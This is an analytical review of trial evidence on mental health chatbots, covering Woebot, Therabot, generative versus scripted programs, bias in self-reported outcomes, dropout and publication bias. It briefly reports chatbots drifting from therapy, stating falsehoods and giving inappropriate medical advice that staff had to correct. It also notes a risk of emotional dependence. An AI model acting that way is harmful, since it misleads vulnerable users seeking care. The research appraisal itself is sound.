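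*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in patients aged 13 to 17 who had come to a children's hospital with depression or anxiety. For four weeks, 71 used a version of Woebot made for teenagers and 70 had group CBT by video. The researchers, several of whom worked for Woebot's maker, set the margin at 2 points on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 with one question removed and has a maximum score of 24.

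Woebot passed, with its users scoring 0.67 points better on average at the end. The interval ran from 2.30 points better to 0.82 points worse. Among the 82 participants who followed their treatment as planned, the unfavorable end was 0.86 points worse. This is much better evidence for parity than anything in Zhong and colleagues' review, because the same hospital randomly assigned similar teenagers to treatment by a program or by people.

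The 2-point margin was wide, however. The researchers expected scores to have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, so the margin was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than the average benefit of a chatbot over all kinds of controls in Sohn and colleagues' review. If four sessions of group CBT improved scores by only 1.5 points more than no treatment, a program with no effect could still fall within the margin. But Woebot would also have passed with a margin of 1 point.

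The trial also had no untreated group. Depression might have fallen equally in both groups because both treatments worked, or because the teenagers would have improved anyway. In the Kai trial, for example, group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. Without the waitlist, a reader might have concluded that the therapy worked and that Kai worked even better.

The therapy that Woebot matched was also modest. The researchers cut the hospital's existing CBT groups from six sessions to four so that both treatments would last equally long. Teenagers who declined to join the trial could attend a CBT group while they waited for individual care. The trial therefore supports using Woebot in place of a short course that the hospital offered as a stopgap. Testing whether a chatbot can replace the individual therapy those teenagers were waiting for would require a trial comparing the two, with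 a stricter margin and preferably a third group that receives neither.

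## How weaknesses in the trials could inflate the effect

A good comparison group helps only if researchers also assign people fairly, keep them in the trial and measure both groups the same way. Several review teams check this with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing risk of bias. Raters answer set questions about five parts, or domains, of a trial and judge each as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The whole trial is rated high risk if any domain is, and low risk only if all five are.

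By this standard the chatbot evidence looks poor. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of their 39 trials at high risk. Feng and colleagues, who gave that rating to 25 of their 31 trials of adolescents and young adults, also reported how the trials did in each domain:

| Domain | How it could distort a chatbot trial | Usual direction | Trials at high risk, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Staff foresee the next assignment and steer keener or less ill people to the chatbot | Inflates the effect | 0 |
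| Deviations from the assigned treatment | Controls find another chatbot or a therapist | Shrinks it | 7 |
| | Researchers leave out people who hardly used the program | Inflates it | |
| Missing data | Dissatisfied users leave before the last questionnaire | Inflates it | 14 |
| Outcome measurement | People who know their group rate their own symptoms | Inflates it | 16 |
| Selective reporting | Researchers publish the scale or date with the best result | Inflates it | 2 |

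Randomization is the least concerning of the possible weaknesses. Feng and colleagues had some concerns about it in five trials, because the reports lacked detail about the method or the groups differed at the start, and no concerns in the other 26. Gong and colleagues judged that 25 of 29 trials generated the random sequence adequately, though 16 reports did not make clear whether anyone could foresee the next assignment. When software assigns people as they sign up, staff have little chance to interfere.

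Deviations from the intended treatment can bias the result in either direction. People in the control group who know they aren't getting the chatbot may look for help elsewhere, which makes the chatbot look less effective than it is. The seven trials rated at high risk of bias in this domain excluded many participants from the analysis, which more often makes a chatbot look better.

### When participants rate their own symptoms

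Sohn and colleagues marked trials down most often for outcome measurement, because participants rate their own symptoms knowing which group they are in. Hopeful chatbot users may give slightly more positive answers than people on a waitlist.

Sohn and colleagues found an average effect on depression of about 1.5 PHQ-9 points, so even a small bias in how participants answer could explain much of it. A 1-point difference between the groups' answers that was unrelated to their symptoms would account for two thirds of the effect. That difference would appear if half the chatbot users rated one symptom a step lower than they otherwise would have, and half the controls rated one a step higher.

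Hope can also change how people actually feel. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, distinguish this effect, called performance bias, from assessment bias. In performance bias, people feel better because they expect to, or worse because they are disappointed with the group they were assigned to. Their mood really changes, even if the chatbot's exercises did not cause the change. In assessment bias, people's answers change but their mood does not. The 1-point shift above is assessment bias, so it would not help a patient.

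Defenders of chatbots can reply that psychotherapy trials can't blind participants either, and that the person who feels distress is the natural one to report it.

Miguel and colleagues tested whether self-report exaggerates the benefit in 91 randomized trials of psychotherapy for depression, with 7,250 participants. Every trial measured depression by both self-report and clinician rating. The average effect was smaller on self-report (0.75) than on the clinicians' ratings (0.87), a difference of 0.12 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). The difference was 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) when the clinicians did not know who had received therapy. If hopeful patients had been exaggerating their improvement, the effect should have been larger on self-report.

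This is the best available answer to the worry about self-report, and it makes a shift as large as 1 point less likely, but the question remains open for chatbots. A clinician learns about sleep, guilt and low mood mainly by asking, so a patient who plays down symptoms on a questionnaire may do the same in an interview. The psychotherapy in these trials was individual, group or guided self-help, all of which involve a person supporting the patient, while most chatbots work without human support. Miguel and colleagues also rated the certainty of their result as low.

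Evidence from other fields is mixed. In dentistry, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* reports effects 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that did not keep both patients and assessors unaware of the treatment (interval 0.06 to 0.32). Subtracting 0.19 from Sohn and colleagues' average effect would leave 0.12. But dental outcomes are very different from mood, and the unblinded trials may have had other faults. According to *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), research on whether unblinded trials give biased answers is inconsistent.

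Blinding is easier in trials of chatbots than in trials of human therapists. A trial comparing MYLO with ELIZA, for example, can give both groups a chatbot without telling participants which one the researchers expect to work. A waitlist trial can't blind participants this way, but clinicians could still rate them without knowing their group.

### When people leave before the end

Chatbot trials lose many participants. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covered 41 trials and found that about 22% of chatbot users dropped out before the final assessment. The figure was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Six trials lost more than half of their chatbot group. These figures may be too low, because small, short trials with high dropout seemed to be missing from the published record.

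Dropout can bias a trial's result if the people who leave differ from those who stay, whereas random dropout only makes the result less precise. For example, a trial might test a chatbot that has no effect, with 100 people per group. If everyone completed the final questionnaire, 80 people in each group would average 9 on the PHQ-9 and the other 20 would average 14, so both groups would average 10. But the 20 chatbot users who feel worst get fed up with the program and don't complete the questionnaire, while ten controls leave for reasons unrelated to their mood. The remaining chatbot users average 9 and the remaining controls average 10, so the researchers find a false benefit of 1 point, or 0.2 standard deviations.

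Equal dropout in the two groups would not have prevented this bias. If 20 controls had left at random instead of 10, the false benefit would still have been 1 point. Dropout can also make a chatbot look less effective than it is, if users quit because they feel better and no longer need it.

The usual remedy, an intention-to-treat analysis, fully corrects for the exclusion of people who gave up on the chatbot but still answered the questionnaires. When people didn't answer, researchers have to estimate their scores, commonly by assuming that they did about as well as others with similar earlier scores. If the 20 unhappy users had started with scores similar to everyone else's, this method would put their final scores near 9, and the false benefit would remain. Persuading them to answer would help more. If ten of the 20 filled in the last questionnaire, the false benefit would fall to about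 0.4 points.

Many trials do not use an intention-to-treat analysis, which partly corrects for dropout. Of the 29 trials Gong and colleagues reviewed, 13 used one, while the other 16 analyzed only the people who finished. Jabir and colleagues found that 29 of their 41 trials reported an intention-to-treat analysis.

Without its largest study, He and colleagues' review shows higher dropout among users of conversational agents (about 28%) than among controls (about 16%). With that study included, the review reports the opposite pattern, with dropout of 39% among users and 58% among controls. The study is almost certainly the nonrandomized Japanese one mentioned earlier, because it has the same number of participants and exactly the same total losses, even though the review was meant to cover only randomized trials. According to Gaffney and colleagues, the Japanese study lost 1,846 of 2,109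 controls and 132 of 559 chatbot users, besides the 236 light users whom the researchers excluded.

Jabir and colleagues found that the odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high with a chatbot as without one (interval 1.10 to 1.48). If 22% of chatbot users drop out, that means about 18% of controls do. In the shorter trials, chatbot users had higher odds of dropping out than people on a waitlist (odds ratio 1.52), but not than people in active control groups (0.96). People on a waitlist may stay in the trial because they are still expecting the program.

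If the people who left both groups would have scored 5 points worse than those who stayed, dropout of 22% in the chatbot group and 18% in the control group would create a false benefit of only 0.2 points. If controls left at random, which is less likely, the false benefit would be 1.1 points. In that case, the missing chatbot users would have to score about 7 points worse than the rest to produce the whole 1.5-point effect. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the average effect on depression, but it could easily account for the result of a trial that lost half its users.

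### What researchers choose to publish

Researchers who measure depression on two scales, or after two weeks and again after four, can choose which result to publish. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, there are 50 people in each group and the two scales have a correlation of 0.7. Always publishing the better of the two results would inflate the effect by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. That is small, but choosing among time points, subgroups and ways of handling missing data could inflate it further.

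Jabir and colleagues found that 18 of the 41 trials they reviewed did not cite a protocol or statistical analysis plan. Without one, readers cannot check whether the researchers picked a favorable result to publish. Feng and colleagues had some concerns about 12 of the 31 trials they reviewed, because they could find no protocol or registration or because the published outcomes differed slightly from the planned ones. They judged that the researchers in two more trials had probably selected their results from several available.

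People with a stake in a chatbot have more reason to make choices that favor it. The RoB 2 risk-of-bias tool has no domain for conflicts of interest, and reviewers have rarely measured them. Jabir and colleagues found industry funding in 13 of the 41 trials they reviewed. More chatbot users dropped out of these trials than out of publicly funded ones (20% against 17% in short trials, and 32% against 23% in long ones), but neither difference was statistically significant. Their review was about dropout, so it did not compare effects on symptoms.

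The three largest recent analyses, by Sohn and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues, examined whether features such as the type of control or the length of the program go with larger effects, but they did not examine funding or authorship. Funding alone would be an incomplete measure of developers' stake in the result. A university laboratory that tests its own chatbot with a public grant has no industry funding, yet it has every reason to hope for a good result. It is still unknown whether developers' own trials find larger benefits than independent ones, but a future review could answer this fairly easily.

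### Trials that nobody published

Whole trials can also be missing from a review. Reviewers look for signs of this in a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise trials at the top. The results of small trials vary widely by chance, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel that is wide at the bottom. If small trials with poor results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty.

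Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line through the trials:

g = a + b × SE

The more precise trials get more weight. If b is clearly different from zero, effect size depends on trial size. In the five invented trials used earlier, b is 4.2 (P is about .007), and the fitted effect rises from about zero for the trial with 200 people per group to 0.75 for the trial with 25 per group. Reviewers usually want at least ten trials before they rely on the test.

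Sohn and colleagues found this asymmetry for depression (P = .002) but not for anxiety (P = .098). The usual formula for the standard error of g includes g itself, so a trial with a large effect gets a slightly larger standard error, which can produce a false positive. Sohn and colleagues therefore also ran a modified test, which was significant for depression too. The paper reports a P value of .007 for this test, but the t statistic printed beside it corresponds to about .03.

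Small trials can differ from large ones for reasons other than missing publications, such as differences in whom they recruit. Six trials in Sohn and colleagues' depression analysis had more than 250 participants. Five of these tested people not selected for symptoms, among whom chatbots had almost no effect, and none tested a clinical sample. The large trials may show small effects because their participants had few depressive symptoms to reduce. Sohn and colleagues also warn that the tests become less accurate when results vary as much as these do. The asymmetry is a reason to suspect that trials are missing, but it can't establish whether any are or how many.

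Trim-and-fill is meant to correct the average effect for asymmetry in the funnel plot. It estimates how many extreme small trials on one side have no counterpart on the other, removes them and recalculates the center. It then restores those trials, adds a made-up mirror image of each, and averages the whole set. In He and colleagues' review, this added three trials to the depression analysis and lowered the effect from 0.29 to 0.26.

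Feng and colleagues found that Egger's test was significant for overall mental distress (P = .01), but trim-and-fill added no trials, and the adjusted effect was 0.37 compared with an original 0.35. They concluded that publication bias had a negligible impact. But with no trials added, trim-and-fill corrected nothing, so the small change must come from some other difference in the calculation. Trim-and-fill also works poorly when true effects vary widely, so the absence of added trials is only weak evidence that publication bias was negligible.

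Gong and colleagues found no significant asymmetry for depression (P = .34) or anxiety (P = .36). They included only people who already had symptoms, which is consistent with mixed populations causing some of the asymmetry elsewhere. But they did not search trial registries, where they could have found trials that were completed but never published. Sohn and colleagues excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, and Feng and colleagues excluded preprints. These rules keep out some poor research, but also some of the trials whose absence the asymmetry tests are meant to detect.

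Publication bias would have to be severe to explain the whole effect. If ten unpublished trials with no effect were added to the 38 in Sohn and colleagues' analysis, with all trials weighted equally, the average effect on depression would fall from 0.31 to about 0.25. Halving the original 0.31 would take 38 such trials. Fewer would be enough if the unpublished trials had found that chatbots made people worse.

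### Why reviewers rate the same trials differently

The share of trials rated at high risk of bias depends heavily on who rates them. In the table, the ratings for the reviews by Leung and colleagues and by Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues come from Tieu and colleagues' overview.

| Review | Trials rated | At high risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 35 | 90% |
| Feng and colleagues | 31 | 25 | 81% |
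| Gong and colleagues (depression) | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| He and colleagues | 32 | 13 | 41% |
| Leung and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Jabir and colleagues | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (depression) | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0 | 0% |

The choice of trials explains only part of this variation. Sohn and colleagues rated all but four of their trials as high risk, so at least six of the ten trials they share with Huang and colleagues must have a high rating from Sohn's team and a lower one from Huang's.

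Risk-of-bias ratings differ between review teams mainly because the teams treat self-reported outcomes differently. In RoB 2, raters decide whether participants' knowledge of their group could have influenced their answers, which leads to "some concerns", or was likely to have done so, which leads to "high risk". Either judgment is defensible for a hopeful participant filling in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. A team that consistently chooses the second will rate nearly every chatbot trial as high risk.

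He and colleagues rated 8 trials as having a low risk of bias, 11 as having some risk and 13 as having a high risk. They used an older Cochrane tool with seven domains, one of which covers whether participants and staff were blinded. Because such blinding is almost impossible in these trials, they did not rate a whole trial as high risk just because it was high risk in that domain. Only 16 of their 32 trials tested chatbots in the ordinary sense, and the rest tested virtual humans, avatars and virtual reality programs, so their trials also differ from those of Sohn and colleagues.

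Gong and colleagues also used the older tool, which has a separate domain for whether outcome assessors were blinded. They rated nine of their 29 trials at high risk of bias in that domain. At least 17 of the trials used the PHQ-9, in which participants assess their own symptoms, so they can't have automatically rated self-reported outcomes as high risk.

Raters within one team disagree as well. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Feng and colleagues' raters had kappas of 0.47 to 0.52 across the five domains before they discussed their differences. If each rater had rated half the trials high risk and half low, a kappa of 0.5 would mean they disagreed on one trial in four. The raters for He and colleagues agreed more often, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.93.

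Reviewers also disagree about the risk of bias in trials of other treatments. For trials of physical therapy, *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* reports a kappa of 0.82 between reviews on whether researchers had concealed the next assignment, but −0.04 on the blinding of participants and staff. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, the overall kappa was 0.02. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk and the outside raters rated 31, mostly because they disagreed about when to call a risk "high" rather than "unclear". *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* reports large disagreement about hypertension trials too. All three papers concern the older tool, so agreement may be better with RoB 2, though the table gives little sign of it.

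A count such as 35 out of 39 therefore partly reflects how strict the raters were, and it does not measure how much bias a trial contains. Trials with a low risk of bias do not find smaller effects, although one might expect them to if the weaknesses inflated results. Among He and colleagues' low-risk trials, the effect on depression was 0.32, compared with 0.29 overall. In Gong and colleagues' review, it was 0.78 in the low-risk trials and 0.59 in the high-risk ones, though only four trials were low risk and their interval ran from 0.32 to 1.23.

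These comparisons are some evidence against a large bias from poor randomization or missing data, because low-risk trials should have less of both. They can't test for bias from self-report, since participants in the low-risk trials also rated themselves. A chatbot trial could test for it by giving participants both a questionnaire and an interview with a clinician who does not know their group. Sohn and colleagues recommend standardized clinician ratings for future trials.

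## Whether generative chatbots do better than scripted ones

Most of the trials described so far tested scripted chatbots, but the chatbots people now use for emotional support are mostly generative, meaning they compose their own replies. How well the older evidence applies to them depends partly on whether they help more than scripted chatbots do.

There are good reasons to expect generative chatbots to do better than scripted ones. A scripted chatbot often repeats itself or misses the point, while a generative one can respond to what the user typed. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this could keep people engaged, make them feel understood and strengthen the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between a patient and whoever is treating them. In psychotherapy, a strong alliance is associated with better outcomes.

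Generative chatbots could also do worse than scripted ones, because a language model can drift away from the therapy or state something false, even if freer conversation makes the program more engaging.

### The first sign of an advantage

In 2023, a review by Li and colleagues gave the first statistical support to the view that generative chatbots do better. Generative chatbots had an average effect on distress of 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for retrieval-based ones. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, the larger effect would be about six points. It is also far above the 0.75 that Miguel and colleagues found for psychotherapy on self-report measures, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

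Only four of the 15 trials that Li and colleagues pooled tested a chatbot they classed as generative:

| Program | Participants | Length | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elomia | 82 students in Ukraine with symptoms | 4 weeks | GPT-2 and BERT, early language models |
| XiaoE | 148 students in China with depressive symptoms | 1 week | Deep learning |
| Replika | 417 students in the United States | 20 minutes | An older type of neural network |
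| Emohaa | 247 adults in China | 3 weeks | A GPT model |

These programs have little in common. The Replika trial measured students' mood before and after a single 20-minute chat, and reviewers disagree about whether XiaoE is generative.

The retrieval-based trials varied just as much. They included trials of a robot for care home residents, a teleconsultation program for people with Parkinson's disease and a chatbot that informed women with breast cancer about their treatment. They also included the larger trial of MYLO against ELIZA, in which both groups talked to a chatbot. Any of these trials could have lowered the retrieval-based average for reasons unrelated to how the programs produced their replies.

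### What later reviews found

Later reviewers had more trials and found much smaller effects.

| Review | Outcome | Generative: g (95% interval) | Trials | Scripted: g (95% interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Depression | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 3 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 8 |
| | Anxiety | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | 5 | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Depression | 0.27 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
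| Zhang and colleagues | All distress | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) | 14 | – | – |
| November 2026 review | Depression | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | – | – | – |
| | Anxiety | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) | – | – | – |

Du and colleagues compared generative chatbots with "rule-based" ones, a group that included retrieval-based programs and so roughly corresponds to scripted chatbots in general. For depression, the generative chatbots had a higher average effect, but only the scripted chatbots' average was statistically significant. The three generative studies gave similar results, so the very wide confidence interval around their average comes mainly from their small number, as it did for the two MYLO trials.

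Du and colleagues compared the two types directly and found that generative chatbots did better on depression by 0.10, with an interval from 0.57 worse to 0.75 better. They call the difference "not practically significant", but the interval includes differences larger than the average effect of a chatbot. The result is therefore too imprecise to show that generative chatbots are better or that the two types are equally good.

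Feng and colleagues found that effects on depression differed significantly between rule-based, retrieval-based and generative chatbots (P = .03). Retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect. The effect of generative chatbots may be large, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. These results are hard to reconcile with the ranking in Li and colleagues' review.

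Sohn and colleagues' collection of 39 trials is the largest, but only 8 of them tested generative chatbots, too few to show whether these work better than scripted ones. Under the assumptions used in the earlier calculation about control groups, the two types' average effects on depression would have to differ by about 0.33 for the difference to be statistically significant. That is more than the average effect of 0.31, so a subgroup test would usually miss the difference even if generative chatbots were 50% more effective than scripted ones.

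Zhang and colleagues pooled only generative and hybrid programs. Their average effect of 0.30 is almost the same as Sohn and colleagues' average for mostly scripted ones. They report 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes they list for the 14 trials add up to 2,375, so they probably counted people once for each outcome. Their prediction interval, −0.85 to 1.67, isn't centered on 0.30 as it should be. Recalculating it from the spread they report gives about −1.0 to 1.6, which is about as wide.

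The wide interval is unsurprising, given how much the trials varied. Two were about students' anxiety over speaking English. In two others, ChatGPT supplied information about anesthesia or a knee replacement. A fifth was the 20-minute Replika trial. These trials are weak evidence on whether a generative chatbot helps someone who is depressed. For depression alone, the average effect was 0.49, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.96. Zhang and colleagues rated five of the 14 trials at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

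The November 2026 review is the largest devoted to generative chatbots. The reviewers screened 19,475 records and kept 20 RCTs, according to Yesil. The small effect on depression was no longer significant after the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, and the effect on anxiety was not significant even before it. Negative feelings improved moderately, but positive feelings did not improve significantly. The reviewers rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias, 4 as raising some concerns and 2 at low risk, and judged the certainty of the evidence low to very low. Few trials followed people beyond three months.

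The same review found that generative chatbots increased engagement and showed more empathy than rule-based ones, but users did not form a stronger alliance with them than with other conversational programs. The trials therefore support the idea that generative chatbots converse better, but not the idea that better conversation creates the stronger alliance that is supposed to improve outcomes.

Yesil goes further and writes that simpler rule-based platforms achieve "equivalent clinical trajectories". But the review compared generative chatbots with mixed controls, and showing equivalence would take trials designed to test it.

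Average effects for generative chatbots have fallen since 2023, even though the models have become much better. Larger and more varied trials probably explain most of the fall, and the reviews don't all measure the same outcome. Still, if fluent conversation were what mainly relieved distress, the averages should have risen.

### The Therabot trial

Much of the optimism about generative chatbots comes from a single trial. Heinz and colleagues used a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They grouped the participants by condition, then randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, a generative chatbot, and the other 104 to a waitlist.

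Users received a daily prompt to talk to Therabot for four weeks, according to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research. The prompts then stopped, but people could keep using the program until the final assessment at eight weeks. Both groups improved, and Therabot's users improved more:

| Condition | Week | Improvement with Therabot | Improvement on waitlist | Difference |
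|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| | 8 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Anxiety | 4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| | 8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 4 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| | 8 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

The figures are points on a different questionnaire for each condition, so the rows can't be compared across conditions. For depression, 3.5 points on the PHQ-9 is more than twice the average benefit in Sohn and colleagues' review.

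Heinz and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder risk. These look large partly because of how they were standardized. Dividing the 3.5-point difference in depression between the groups by the standard deviation of people's improvements, about 6 points, gives an effect of about 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 to 0.6 for anxiety and eating disorder risk. This is still a good result, but it is close to the 0.49 that Schmitz and colleagues found for German prescription apps, mostly in trials of the rule-based program Deprexis.

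People used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which is a lot for a mental health app. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes their trust in it as comparable to what people feel when working with a mental health professional. But no group in the trial received human therapy, so the comparison with human therapists relies on ratings from other research.

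Staff supervised the 106 users' conversations and stepped in 28 times. They did so 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate chatbot reply, such as medical advice. The trial's results may therefore not hold for the same chatbot without staff supervision.

The trial gives good reason to think that Therabot, used this way, is better than waiting. It can't show that the language model was responsible. A scripted program with the same daily prompts, therapeutic content and supervision might have done as well, but no group in the trial used one.

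### Why comparing separate trials cannot isolate the language model

Comparing types of chatbot across trials has the same weakness as comparing types of control group. Trials of generative chatbots also differ from trials of scripted ones in other ways, any of which could produce a difference in average effect.

Generative chatbots could appear more effective than scripted ones just because more of their trials recruited people with symptoms. Suppose both kinds of chatbot have an effect of 0.5 on people with symptoms and 0.1 on people without them. If three quarters of the generative trials recruited people with symptoms, their average effect would be 0.4. If only a quarter of the scripted trials did, their average would be 0.2, half as large.

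Differences between the trials can also come from the reviewers' rules for including them. Zhang and colleagues excluded any trial in which the control group used a chatbot, which removes the most demanding comparisons from the evidence on generative chatbots. Reviews of scripted chatbots often keep such trials, including MYLO against ELIZA. The rule also excluded a Chinese trial of chatbots for positive psychology, because all its control groups used chatbots. That trial tested both a retrieval-based chatbot and a GPT-based one, so it was well suited to comparing the two types.

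Human involvement also complicates the comparison. Du and colleagues' high average for generative chatbots on anxiety includes the three staff-delivered studies mentioned earlier, so staff may have produced some of the effect. Reviewers who try to account for human help may still miss some of it. Zhang and colleagues classed Therabot as having no human assistance, although staff monitored it.

Reviewers can adjust for such differences in a statistical model, but with 8 or 14 generative trials they can examine only two or three at once, so Zhang and colleagues tested three characteristics. The year of the trial, the therapy, the amount of use and the severity of symptoms could also matter, and in a small set of trials several of these may vary together.

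### What a head-to-head trial must hold constant

A fair test would randomly assign similar people to a generative or a scripted version of the same program. Both versions should have the same exercises, reminders, screen design and human supervision. Participants shouldn't know which version the researchers expect to do better. If one group gets CBT and the other gets open-ended sympathy, the language model is only one of the differences between the two treatments.

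Time spent is harder to control for. If people talk longer to the generative chatbot because the conversation is better, the extra time is part of its effect, and requiring equal use in both groups would hide that. Researchers should give both groups the same access, let them use their chatbot as much as they want, and record how much they use it.

Researchers need to check that the generative chatbot delivers the intended therapy. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used simulated users and clinical experts to assess how well a GPT-4o chatbot delivered behavioral activation, a treatment that helps people return to rewarding activities. If a generative chatbot does no better than a scripted one, such a check helps show whether conversation adds no benefit or the chatbot failed to deliver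 the treatment.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Woebot's maker randomly assigned 160 adults to use a generative or a rule-based version of the same conversational program for two weeks. The two groups had similar results on most measures of satisfaction, engagement and bond with the program. The clearest difference was in empathy, with the generative version accurately recognizing and responding to users' statements 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one.

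This matches the November 2026 review, since the generative program was better at empathy but no better at forming a bond. However, the trial was exploratory and meant to examine users' experience and safety, so it does not show whether one version relieved distress more than the other.

A trial of that size would also be too small to find a realistic difference in symptoms. With about 80 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.44, but Du and colleagues' two averages for depression differ by 0.14. Detecting a difference that small would take about 800 people per group, several times as many as in any generative trial in Zhang and colleagues' review.

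Researchers may reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth a trial of 1,600 people. But a language model can cost more to run and needs more safeguards than a script, so a health service choosing between them would want to know whether the language model helps people more. If the benefits are about equal, the service should choose based on safety, cost and how many people keep using the program.

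### From the tested chatbots to the ones people use

Few people can use Therabot and similar specialized programs. People mostly use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, or companion apps. Among US adults aged 18 to 24, 34.1% have used a generative chatbot for their mental health, according to Wong (2026), in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used one for mental health advice in 2025, according to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

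Research on whether these chatbots work lags far behind their use. A 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* covered 160 studies of mental health chatbots and found that only 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes how this finding turned into a widely repeated claim that only 16% of language-model chatbot interventions have undergone rigorous efficacy testing. The original figure is a share of published studies, so it doesn't measure how many chatbots on the market have been through a trial. That share is probably lower, since most products never appear in a study.

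Bucher, Egger and colleagues (2025), in *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental health care. Most examined whether the technology worked, and only a few examined whether patients got better. Many did not clearly state which language model they used, so their results are hard to apply to any current product.

General-purpose models have had even less testing as treatment. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 studies published up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 tested a model on existing records, and only seven collected data as people interacted with a model. Screening and diagnosis was the most common subject, with 29 studies, while ten studies concerned support for treatment.

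Leung, Johnson and colleagues also excluded self-help outside clinical care, which is how most people use these assistants, so their review can't show whether people who confide in ChatGPT on their own feel better for it. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support routine unsupervised use for therapeutic conversation, and warn that wide availability doesn't mean the assistants are ready for clinical use.

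The tested models are also old, which adds to the difficulty. Leung, Johnson and colleagues searched until 2026 but could combine results only for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some trials in Zhang and colleagues' review tested GPT-2 or earlier models. Current models retain far more of a conversation and follow it much better, so some of the failures that annoyed users in these trials may no longer occur. Leung, Johnson and colleagues point out that newer models may also bring new risks.

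Better conversation might make current assistants more helpful than the tested programs, but it doesn't guarantee that. In CBT, much of the work takes place between sessions, when people test their thoughts or change what they do, so even a very good reply won't help much if the user does nothing differently afterward. Therabot's daily prompts to practice an exercise and the research staff reading its conversations could each have contributed to its result, and general-purpose assistants don't normally have either.

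In one recent trial, giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce depression or anxiety over a full year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). About one in eight women has depressive symptoms around the time of birth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*), so most mothers in a program open to all would have few symptoms to relieve. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that offering a chatbot to everybody would help, but it is a poor guide to how the same chatbot would affect mothers who are already depressed.

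The most encouraging evidence for companion apps is a comparison within Zhang and colleagues' review. Chatbots that mainly offered social interaction or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while task-based ones had an effect of almost zero, a statistically significant difference (P = .04). Zhang and colleagues suggest that people respond to a sympathetic program much as they do to a sympathetic person, and recommend making chatbots warmer.

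This finding doesn't show that companionship works better than therapy exercises. Zhang and colleagues counted giving information and teaching skills as tasks, along with delivering a mental health intervention. That puts programs that explain an operation or help people practice English in the same category as a CBT course, though such programs wouldn't be expected to do much for depression. The comparison also has the usual weakness of comparing separate trials, and it draws on only 14. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to give people with similar symptoms either a warm, open-ended chatbot or one that teaches exercises.

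A good result for one companion chatbot would not apply to the rest. The trial of Douyin's companion bot is unusual in testing a product from a mass-market platform, but other companies' apps have different models, personalities and rules about what the chatbot may say. A company can also change all of these in an update. Zhang and colleagues also warn of emotional dependence, which a short trial that measures symptoms might not detect.

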